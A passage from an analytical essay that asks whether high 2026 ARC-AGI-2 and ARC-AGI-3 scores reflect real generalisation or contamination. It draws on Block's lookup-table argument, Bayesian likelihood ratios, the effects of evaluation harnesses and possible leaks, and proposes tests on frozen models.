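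The reports from Faisal and EconoTimes don't describe the training data behind Chen's system. More is known about other entries. Frieder used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and, in one selected submission for each competition, added a round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on records of the agent's own work. The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard.

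Nguyen and Trinh used the same base model for their best ARC-AGI-2 entry. They removed parts of it to fit the competition's hardware, using ARC training puzzles to help choose what to keep, and scored 56.67%. Since both entries started from the same model, exposure to ARC puzzles in its original training can't by itself explain the 30-point difference between them. The harness, the later training and the use of the hardware must account for much of the difference, though that exposure could still have raised both scores.

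Nguyen and Trinh's other reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 44.03% after training on its own reasoning traces. ARC Prize had already measured the original model at 42.36% without the competition's time limit, so almost all of that ability came from earlier training that their disclosure does not cover.

A model's score is easier to interpret if the model was trained from scratch. Faisal mentions one such model, with 76 million weights, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, compared with TRM's 8% a year earlier. The newer model can't have seen ARC puzzles in a web crawl, but its developers may have trained it on large numbers of generated ones.

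ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports a score of 16.53%, 13.7 times that of the first milestone winner, which therefore scored about 1.2%. The milestone deadline was 30 June, and the winning entry reached 72.56% by the end of the competition. Nobody could have achieved this by training on the hidden games. Better agents and better base models are likely causes, though some of the newer models may also have trained on material about the public games, which had been available since March.

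### Is test-time training contamination?

The examples in each test puzzle are meant to let the solver learn the rule, and a person studies them too. Test-time training uses these examples, which can look like cheating because they come from the test puzzles. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* argues that HRM's method is not a data leak, since the model never trains on the test answers. Training on the examples stores a program for the puzzle in the model's weights. *How to Train Your HRM* treats this training as necessary because each puzzle has a new rule.

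Learning from the supplied examples doesn't count as contamination, because the test should measure the ability to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize evidently agrees, as it gave TRM first place and CompressARC third place in its 2025 paper awards.

There is reason to treat a system that trains on all the test puzzles together differently from CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is solving. Training on all the puzzles lets a system learn which ideas are common in the test. A developer could measure this advantage by running the same solver both ways. If it scored 40% when trained on all the puzzles together and 25% when trained on each one alone, the extra 15 points would come from learning across the test set. That is real learning, but the higher score would not measure how well the solver handles a single unfamiliar puzzle.

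The altered copies also contain human knowledge, because developers who train a system on recoloured and rotated puzzles build in the assumption that colour and direction usually don't matter. Most ARC solvers get some help of this kind, so it isn't a reason to reject the method, but it does make the system's learning look more efficient than it is. HRM, for example, may need only three examples from the puzzle's author, but it trains on hundreds of altered versions of them.

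The timing of the training also affects how strong the evidence is. In a competition, the system trains after the developers have submitted their code, so they can't use the hidden puzzles to improve it. With public puzzles, they can train the system, check its answers, change the settings and train again, so the same method gives much weaker evidence of generalisation.

Whether learning changes the model's weights seems less important. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agents never update their weights on the test games and rely on files of notes instead. An agent that stored the same discoveries in its weights would know no more about the game, so it would be odd to call one method reasoning and the other contamination.

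## What can be inferred from performance alone

Outsiders seldom have a commercial model's training data, or a second copy of the model trained without the puzzles. Usually they have only its score, and many people go straight from the score to a conclusion about ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. For grid puzzles, the full argument would be:

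1. The system scored high on the test.
2. The test puzzles were not in its training material.
3. Without that exposure, only a system that can generalise could score high.
4. Therefore, the system can generalise.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows, so anyone who objects to the argument has to show that one of the three is false or doubtful.

The score is usually the least doubtful part of a result, but it measures the model and its harness together, and changing the memory settings alone can raise or lower it substantially.

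It is harder to establish that the puzzles were absent from training. Reddy and Karmakar tried two outside checks on the same 513 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. A web search found much of the wording together with the right answer for 13.8% of the questions. They also hid a wrong answer option or a single word and asked six models to fill the gap, which flagged 72.5% of the questions on average. Neither figure measures exposure directly, because a web page may never have entered a model's training data, and a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

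Inferring generalisation from a high score assumes that the model had no prior exposure and that a model without exposure would have to generalise to score high. "Exposure" must mean the same thing in both assumptions. If it means only exposure to the test puzzles themselves, a well-kept held-out set can rule it out, but a model with enough practice on similar puzzles might still score high without being able to handle a new kind of rule. If it also includes near copies and dense sampling of similar puzzles, the second assumption is more plausible, but outsiders have almost no way to show that a commercial model had no exposure.

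### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that would perform perfectly on the Turing Test without any intelligence. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

If the test lasts an hour, the number of conversations that anyone could type is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers listing all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

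This machine could respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block makes the same point with a chess player, Jones, who appears brilliant to two grandmasters because he plays both at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as looking it up, don't count as intelligent. Martians with mental machinery quite different from humans' could still be intelligent.

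A lookup table that listed every possible grid puzzle with its answer would get full marks on a hidden set even if nobody had leaked it. So a high score without a leak does not strictly require a system that can work out rules. One existing harness works like this table on a tiny scale, replaying recorded human moves through the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that a lookup table able to pass the test must be unintelligent. Someone might create one automatically by converting a program that models a human mind into a table of its responses. The table would then be an optimised version of that program, "with the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". NVARC's competition entry was a little like this, since large models did much of the reasoning in advance and a small model trained on the results.

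To predict how a solver will do on new puzzles, an evaluator needs to know where its stored material runs out, but doesn't need to settle whether the store counts as intelligent. McDermott's table, too, stops working after an hour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the simpler case of a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12.

### Why no table could be large enough

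The obvious reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

A grid puzzle with three example pairs and one test input contains seven grids. If each grid is two by two, the puzzle has 28 cells, and with ten possible colours there are 10²⁸ ways to fill them. Treating recoloured, rotated and reflected versions as the same puzzle cuts this to about 3 × 10²⁰. With ten-by-ten grids there are 10⁷⁰⁰ ways, and grouping equivalent versions makes little difference. Most of these are random patterns with no rule, but excluding them still leaves a vast number of puzzles. The single rule "reflect the grid" gives 10⁴⁰⁰, because its four inputs can be anything.

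Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics:

```
                            log2(bits of storage)
longest test (seconds)  =  ------------------------------------
                            bits of conversation per second
```

Shieber assumed that conversation carries about 16.7 bits a second, and very generously allowed one bit of storage in every cube of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide. A lookup table the size of the universe could then cover 37 seconds of conversation. Signals also have to cross the table in time for the machine to reply, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. More space would make little difference, because each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times larger.

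Block accepts that the machine may be impossible to build but says it only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. An evaluator is asking about a real model on a real computer, and can ignore explanations that would need a memory larger than the universe. Shieber (2006) proposes a similar compromise, treating a pass on the Turing Test as statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence.

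A partial table is a more realistic worry than a complete one. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, considers a book that lists the sums of twenty ten-digit numbers. A complete book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A book with 10²⁰ entries, roughly the most Levesque thought anyone could store, would almost never contain a randomly chosen list of numbers.

But people write grid puzzles that other people can solve, using a small set of familiar ideas such as symmetry and counting, so the puzzles aren't random. A much smaller store could therefore be useful if it held the right things.

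### A store of parts

Levesque's example also shows that a small amount of stored information can be enough to answer a huge number of questions. Someone who has never learned to add sits in a room with a different book, which contains the sums of all pairs of single digits and instructions for adding longer numbers column by column, carrying as necessary. The book is about the size of a pamphlet, but with it the person can correctly add all 10²⁰⁰ lists. Levesque argues that a person who learned this book would really know how to add.

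Levesque is concerned with whether the method extends to new cases. With perhaps one more page, the pamphlet would work for lists of any length. A complete table of sums for pairs of ten-digit numbers would be vastly larger than the pamphlet, but someone who only looked up answers in it would have no method for adding three numbers.

A puzzle solver could store 50 operations, such as finding the odd cell, copying its colour and filling a grid. It would try every sequence of three on the examples and apply the first one that fits to the test input. This solver could handle nearly any puzzle in its family, including ones nobody has written yet, although two sequences may sometimes fit the same examples. The argument from size does not apply to it because 50 operations fit on a page.

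A solver that searches combinations of 50 operations does not succeed by memorising particular puzzles, since it has to find out which rule applies each time. Given enough time, it can also extend its search to sequences of four operations. But if a puzzle requires completing a symmetrical pattern and no combination of the 50 operations can do that, the solver will fail however long it searches. Training on densely sampled puzzles might give a language model a similar store of operations, since a million practice puzzles can cover nearly all of a small family of rules.

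Block anticipated something like this too, suggesting that a hybrid machine with a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people. The tricks would resemble those in a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. When someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

If the test puzzles were new and the sample was large enough, a high score is good evidence that the system, with that harness, can solve most puzzles drawn in the same way. That is generalisation, because the system has gone beyond the particular puzzles it trained on. But as the fragment solver shows, this generalisation may not extend beyond the family of rules in the test. To support a claim about other kinds of rule, the test has to include some.

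*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that even in Block's example, the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott similarly points out that the machine depends on a fixed time limit and on judges who can't compare notes. Someone who can only test a system from the outside could therefore use a longer or more varied test to expose a lookup table that a shorter test would miss.

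### Evidence as a comparison

A score is evidence of generalisation if a system that can generalise to new kinds of rule is more likely to achieve it than one that relies on dense sampling. Such a score is useful even if it doesn't rule out every alternative.

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely. If a high score has the same chance under both, it leaves the evaluator's belief in generalisation at 50%. But suppose the chance of a high score is 0.9 if the system can generalise and 0.2 if it relies on dense sampling. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives:

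```
                             0.5 × 0.9
belief afterwards  =  -------------------------  ≈  0.82
                       0.5 × 0.9  +  0.5 × 0.2
```

If an agent has a 0.9 chance of achieving a given score through generalisation and a 0.2 chance through contamination, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. This ratio measures how strongly the score favours generalisation over contamination. Here, it raises belief in generalisation from 50% to about 82%.

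The design of the test affects both chances. The invented figures below illustrate why the same high score can be strong evidence on one test and no evidence on another. Each row starts from a belief of 50%.

| Test | Chance of a high score if it generalises | Chance if it relies on dense sampling | Belief after a high score | Belief after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public puzzles | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
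| Hidden puzzles like the public ones | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Hidden puzzles with new kinds of rule | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Hidden puzzles on enormous grids | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 49% |

Keeping the puzzles secret adds little by itself in the second row, but using new kinds of rule makes the test much more informative. Failure on the enormous grids provides hardly any evidence, because almost any system would fail.

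The chance of a high score under dense sampling is hard to estimate because it depends on how many kinds of rule a company has generated for training, which outsiders don't know. If that chance were 0.6 instead of 0.2, belief that the agent generalises would be only 60% after a high score on the new rules. The chance may also rise over time, as a format becomes familiar and more practice material appears.

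The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who gave generalisation a 10% chance would reach 33% after the same result. Passing a second test with the same likelihood ratio would raise the even-handed evaluator's estimate from 82% to 95%, but only if the tests were independent. If the company's practice puzzles covered both tests, passing the first would make passing the second much more likely.

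A leak is a third possible explanation for a high score. Suppose the evaluator gives a leak a 10% chance and divides the rest equally between generalisation and dense sampling. If a leak would produce a high score 95% of the time, the probability of generalisation after a high score is 69%, compared with 82% when leaks are ignored. These categories are simplifications, because a system may combine some ability to generalise with a lot of practice.

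Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar material can provide more evidence than either score alone. For chess, Pleiss and colleagues divide a model's average loss in unfamiliar positions by its average loss in familiar ones, and a ratio near 1 indicates strong generalisation. But the ratio can be misleading. Reasoning improved GPT-5's play in both familiar and random positions, yet its ratio became about 50% worse because the improvement was proportionally larger in familiar positions.

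### Performance and competence

A low score also needs careful interpretation. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a fluent English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

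Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, partly because they have poor control of their hands. But when psychologists showed them scenes in which objects either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, the babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but this might only be because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His vocal tract could not explain that failure.

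Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or adapting the task to each. Image-recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had seemed to make bizarre mistakes, such as labelling a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle or another familiar object. When people in one study also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

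For grid puzzles, researchers could give people the same rows of digits that language models receive, or give each solver the format it handles best. o3 did far better on ConceptARC when the puzzles were given as text rather than images, so its low score on images can't mean that it was unable to find the rules.

This defence can go too far, because someone could blame any failure on some obstacle. It becomes convincing only if the system succeeds once the obstacle is gone. Firestone gives an example where the defence seems not to work. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than guessing. People found the task easy, so human limitations couldn't explain the difference, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from.

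Performance can also exceed competence, as when o3 gave correct grids while stating rules that the puzzles' designers hadn't intended.

### Does the cause of success matter?

Someone who only wants puzzles solved might not care whether a system reasons, recognises patterns or looks things up, as long as it keeps succeeding. Similarly, people who hire a good plumber don't usually ask whether a repair came from first principles or from thirty years of fixing similar leaks.

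Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a strong case for judging systems by how many different tasks they do well, and how reliably. They argue that "intelligence", which benchmarks such as ARC are meant to measure, has no stable definition and doesn't predict how well a model will answer questions, summarise text or write code. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) is otherwise critical of benchmarks but considers them appropriate when the test task is itself the goal, as in reading medical scans.

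The difficulty is the condition that the agent keeps succeeding. Whether it does depends on which puzzles come next, and evidence about why it succeeded before can help predict whether it will.

Suppose two solvers both score 90% on a test. One has practised that kind of puzzle heavily and would score 20% on new kinds, while the other would score 85%. The table shows how they would score on future puzzles, depending on how many are of a new kind.

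| Share of future puzzles that are of a new kind | Heavily practised solver | More general solver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 89.3% | 89.95% |
| 10% | 83% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 87.5% |

If nearly all future puzzles resemble the test, the practical view is right, and a user might as well choose the cheaper solver. If half of them are new in kind, the original score is a very poor guide to how the first solver will do. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) calls benchmark performance "highly unsuitable" as a measure of competence across a range of tasks. That is too sweeping for tasks like those in the benchmark, but a reasonable warning about new kinds of puzzle.

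Defenders of the practical view can reasonably reply that if new kinds of puzzle matter, evaluators should add them to the test and measure performance on them directly. The results would distinguish the two solvers without anyone examining how they work internally or deciding what counts as reasoning. Dhar and colleagues' emphasis on breadth suggests a similar approach.

An evaluator can't test a system on problems that no one has thought of yet, and has to extrapolate from past results instead. It then matters whether earlier successes came from a store of familiar rules or from a method that can find new ones. Knowing which it was doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since even a solver with a good general method will meet problems it can't handle.

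If failures do little harm and are easy to spot, a user can rely on a solver until it starts to fail and then replace it. But the user needs some reason beforehand to expect the solver to work if its first failure on an unfamiliar problem could do serious harm or go unnoticed.

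## Applying the tests to the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results

The best score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose from 0.5% to 100% in about eight months, although no developer was supposed to have seen those games. Outsiders don't have the training data, so they have to judge the result from the scores, the conditions of each run, and what the models wrote and did while playing.

The table combines ARC Prize's published results with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reported from the foundation's announcement of 4 December.

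| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's results table doesn't list the harness used for each score. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes only these two harnesses, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 must come from the adapter. The harness also changes which model leads. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead without it.

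The games are still hard for most other models. Among those the foundation listed in October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%.

### How the score works

*ARC-AGI-3* sets the human baseline for each level at the action count of the "upper-median" player among those who finished. When four or five people finished, this is the third-lowest count.

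Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20. Its efficiency is 10/20, or 0.5, and squaring this gives the level's score:

```
(10 / 20)²  =  0.25  =  25%
```

An agent that beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level, up to a cap, but *ARC-AGI-3* gives two versions of that cap. The formula caps efficiency at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 132%. The text gives a maximum of 115% per level, which would mean applying the cap after squaring. Published totals such as 99.9% are compatible with either version.

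Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels far faster than people do, then needs twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth. Its score for the game depends on the version of the cap:

```
Cap before squaring:   (10 × 1.3225  +  5 × 0.25) / 15  =  96.5%
Cap after squaring:    (10 × 1.15    +  5 × 0.25) / 15  =  85.0%
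```

Fast levels can make up for slow ones, so an agent can get a perfect total without being efficient on every level. But a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed can't make up for an unfinished level. An agent that fails only the last of five levels gets at most 66.7% for that game, which would take 0.6 points off its average over 55 games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, so it must have finished every level of every game.

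A score of 100% represents someone who finishes everything at about the pace of the typical successful player. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) uses the official play logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score counts an agent's actions but not its reasoning or tool calls, so it can reason for as long as it likes before a move. At maximum effort with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

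The foundation also stops an agent that uses more than five times the human median on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn only about 4%. But levels come in sequence, so an agent stopped on level two also cannot attempt the later levels, which are worth more. The low scores from the spring may therefore understate what agents that learn slowly could have done.

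### What the two harnesses let a model remember

The standard harness carries a model's replies into the next turn, where they can serve as notes, but not its private reasoning. In July, OpenAI also found that the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that is only about 42 frames, while people need about 50 actions for level six of the public game VC33.

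The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer already sells. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. It also replaces truncation with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary.

In OpenAI's July experiment, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI reports that the model spent less time on each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game, and that it followed more coherent strategies.

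The experiment is good evidence that poor memory had been holding the model back. OpenAI published a score only for both settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The September results from ARC Prize give a hint:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
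| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With effort set to "none", the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. So most of the gain probably came from a better record of the game itself.

The July experiment can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol had been trained on similar games. The weights were the same in both runs, so any benefit from such training could have contributed to both scores. Better memory might also make that training more useful, since a model that recognises a familiar mechanic on its fifth move could remember it and still apply it on its fiftieth.

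### Could the hidden games have leaked?

A developer that kept the frames from earlier semi-private runs could have trained on them, but those frames show only the levels the model reached. Any level finished within the action limit earns about 4% or more, so a model that scored 0.5% in total finished at most about an eighth of the material, weighted by level. OpenAI's models scored 0.2% in March and 0.43% in the spring, so their logs could have contained very little of the later levels. GPT-5.6 Sol probably got further in July, but that was less than two months before GPT-6 Astra came out. Training on old logs is therefore a poor explanation for Astra's September score. The game files could have leaked some other way, but there is no evidence that they did.

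The gap between the harnesses is also evidence against a leak. A model that had stored the solution to a game should often be able to tell from the current frame what to do next, even without its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it lost that reasoning, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned during the game.

Agno's *ARC AGI Arcade* gives some idea of how much it helps to know a game in advance. Agno, which makes software for agents, had Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash play ARC-AGI-3 games with and without notes from another model's play. The notes raised its score from 37.3 to 96.4 and cut its output from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000. A leak could therefore produce a score near 100%, so Astra's high score doesn't help rule one out.

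This worry applies more to OpenAI's later scores. Since September its computers have received every level of all 55 games several times. As evidence of generalisation, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November therefore depends more on OpenAI having deleted the frames than GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% did.

Google and Anthropic models also scored above 97%, so a leak that explained all the results would have had to reach three competing companies. In the Kaggle competition, open systems running offline scored above 70% on hidden games, so a system can do well on such games without a leak.

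### Could the models have trained on lookalike games?

Practice on similar games is much harder to rule out. The 25 public games had been available for over five months when GPT-6 Astra came out, which gave developers time to generate thousands of games in the same format and train on them.

OpenAI has disclosed little that would settle the matter. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the product of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". A footnote states that the harness changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this covers two memory settings and does not address what the model was trained on.

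If lookalike training had happened, one might expect scores on the games to rise without matching gains on other puzzles. The foundation's results do show a loose connection between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

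Sonnet 5.5 was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at fixed puzzles but scored nine times as high on the games. Practice on similar games could produce this pattern, but so could general training on long tasks that need exploration and planning, which fixed puzzles don't test. The scores in the table may also come from different harnesses, and a difference in memory alone can change a score by tens of points.

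The main evidence against the lookalike explanation is that the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, so training on close copies of the public games would have helped little. More varied training could have helped, but the more varied it is, the harder it is to distinguish its effects from those of broad training on games.

GPT-6 Astra's low action count doesn't settle the question either. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but reports that it now separates people only from brute-force methods. Its researchers found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

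An action count close to a person's rules out blind trial and error, because trying everything would take far more actions. But an agent that works out unfamiliar rules quickly would need few actions, and so would one that had met similar rules before, so the likelihood ratio between these two explanations is probably close to 1.

Knowing where Astra used fewer actions than people would be more informative. People need some moves to find out what the controls do. If Astra skipped those moves even when a game introduced something new, it probably recognised the mechanic. If it experimented as much as people did but made fewer mistakes carrying out its plan, the saving came from better planning. The published averages don't separate exploration from execution.

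### How much of the rise came from the harness?

The most widely shared comparison was between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. OpenAI's announcement also puts the two figures side by side and mentions Astra's harness in a footnote.

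A fairer comparison would keep the harness fixed, but this requires GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score with OpenAI's memory settings, which is missing. A forum commenter, intenex, quoted an estimate of around 30% from an OpenAI scorecard. That is plausible given the 38.3% score on the public games.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points |
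| OpenAI's memory settings | about 30% | 99.9% | about 70 points |
| Difference between harnesses | about 22 points | 37 points | |

TNW's headline is therefore an overstatement. The harness made a large difference, but changing the model made a larger one in both rows, so GPT-6 Astra itself must have improved. The improvement could have come from better general reasoning or from practice on lookalike games.

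OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, but this selection can't have mattered much, because the lowest of Astra's six scores with the adapter was 96.7%.

The foundation's position on harnesses has changed. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* announced that the official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future general intelligence should not need special help. The leaderboard now reports results both with and without a harness. Chollet explained the reasoning after OpenAI's July experiment, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are still not allowed. General settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are "available to all API users". Chollet acknowledged that different companies' settings make comparisons less equal, but accepted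 this as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

This distinction is sensible for judging contamination, because keeping a model's earlier reasoning gives it no information about the games, whereas advice to look for a symbol to match would. The adapter also brings the model's conditions closer to those of the human testers, who could remember what they had just been thinking.

TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a purpose-built harness from NVIDIA, after scoring 30.2% without it. As with Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness, it is hard to say how much the designers contributed to the result.

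### Astra's notes and the case for broader ability

Some of the best evidence that GPT-6 Astra learned during play comes from its notes. With the standard harness, the model developed a shorthand for each game. In S5I5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also noted which cell to click for each operation. In WA30, it noted the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything, and which direction the player was facing.

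Much of this information changes during the game, so the model had to get it from the frames it saw. The notes also combine it with rules about what each control does, as one would expect from a player building a working model of the game.

The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In TU93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It later added one for combat, one for the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. A model that already knew the whole game would have had less reason to build its tools in stages.

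These examples are limited evidence because ARC Prize selected them. They also presumably come from public games, since the foundation published details of them, so Astra could have seen those games in training. The shorthand may be a habit it picked up from practising on many games, even if the facts it recorded were new. Good notation is also not enough to win, since according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 was already translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections when it scored 30.2% in July.

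If GPT-6 Astra became better at learning unfamiliar rules in general, it should also have improved on new material outside grid puzzles. OpenAI tested it on software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, to limit the effect of anything it had read about older ones. Astra turned 39.0% of them into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. TNW reports that OpenAI later raised Sol's figure to 11.5%, then said it was considering changing it back, but the gain is large with either figure. On SRE-Bench, where models must work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and Sol 55.9%.

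However, Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that combines many kinds of task. TNW reports that both scored 61 and that Astra did worse on some tasks, including long-context reasoning. Better general learning ability need not raise every score, especially on tests that mostly measure knowledge. Still, the gains were uneven enough that ARC-AGI-3 alone can't measure overall ability.

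Games outside the benchmark provide a little more evidence. OpenAI points to a run in which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model's training data couldn't have covered the release version of that game, but it could have included a lot about the first Slay the Spire.

### What people concluded from the result

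ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in ability and concluded that it had matched and surpassed people on the benchmark's measure of action efficiency, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

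These positions are consistent. *ARC-AGI-3* had already said that beating the benchmark would require human-level efficiency on private games that the system "sees for the first time". The scores meet the efficiency requirement, but whether the games were new to Astra in the relevant sense depends on its training.

OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true of the adapter score. With the standard harness, neither Astra nor its successor has passed 71%, and the best score is 81.2%.

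Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of AI hype, was unusually positive. In extracts quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that several reports suggested "a genuine advance" and felt vindicated by the notes, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. The notes do support him on how the model solves games. They are weaker evidence of whether the games were unfamiliar, because a player can also build a symbolic model of a kind of game it has practised.

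### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful test would be to have people write new games after a model's weights are frozen, then run that exact version on them. It would help to write two groups that people find equally hard, one in the ARC-AGI-3 format and one with different controls and a different kind of display. The explanations predict different results:

| Test of a frozen model | Hidden games had leaked | Trained on lookalike games | Broader ability |
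|---|---|---|---|
| New games in the same format | Large drop | Little drop, if practice covered the mechanics | Little drop |
| New games in a different format | Large drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| Known game with one rule changed | Often follows the old rule | Usually adapts | Usually adapts |
| First moves in a hidden game | Heads straight for the goal | Tries familiar mechanics | Tests the controls |
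| Copy trained without lookalike games | Little change | Large drop | Little change |

*Continual-ARC* came close to the test in the first row, but agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the new games that the same model then solved. The games may therefore have drawn on ideas that its training data already covered well.

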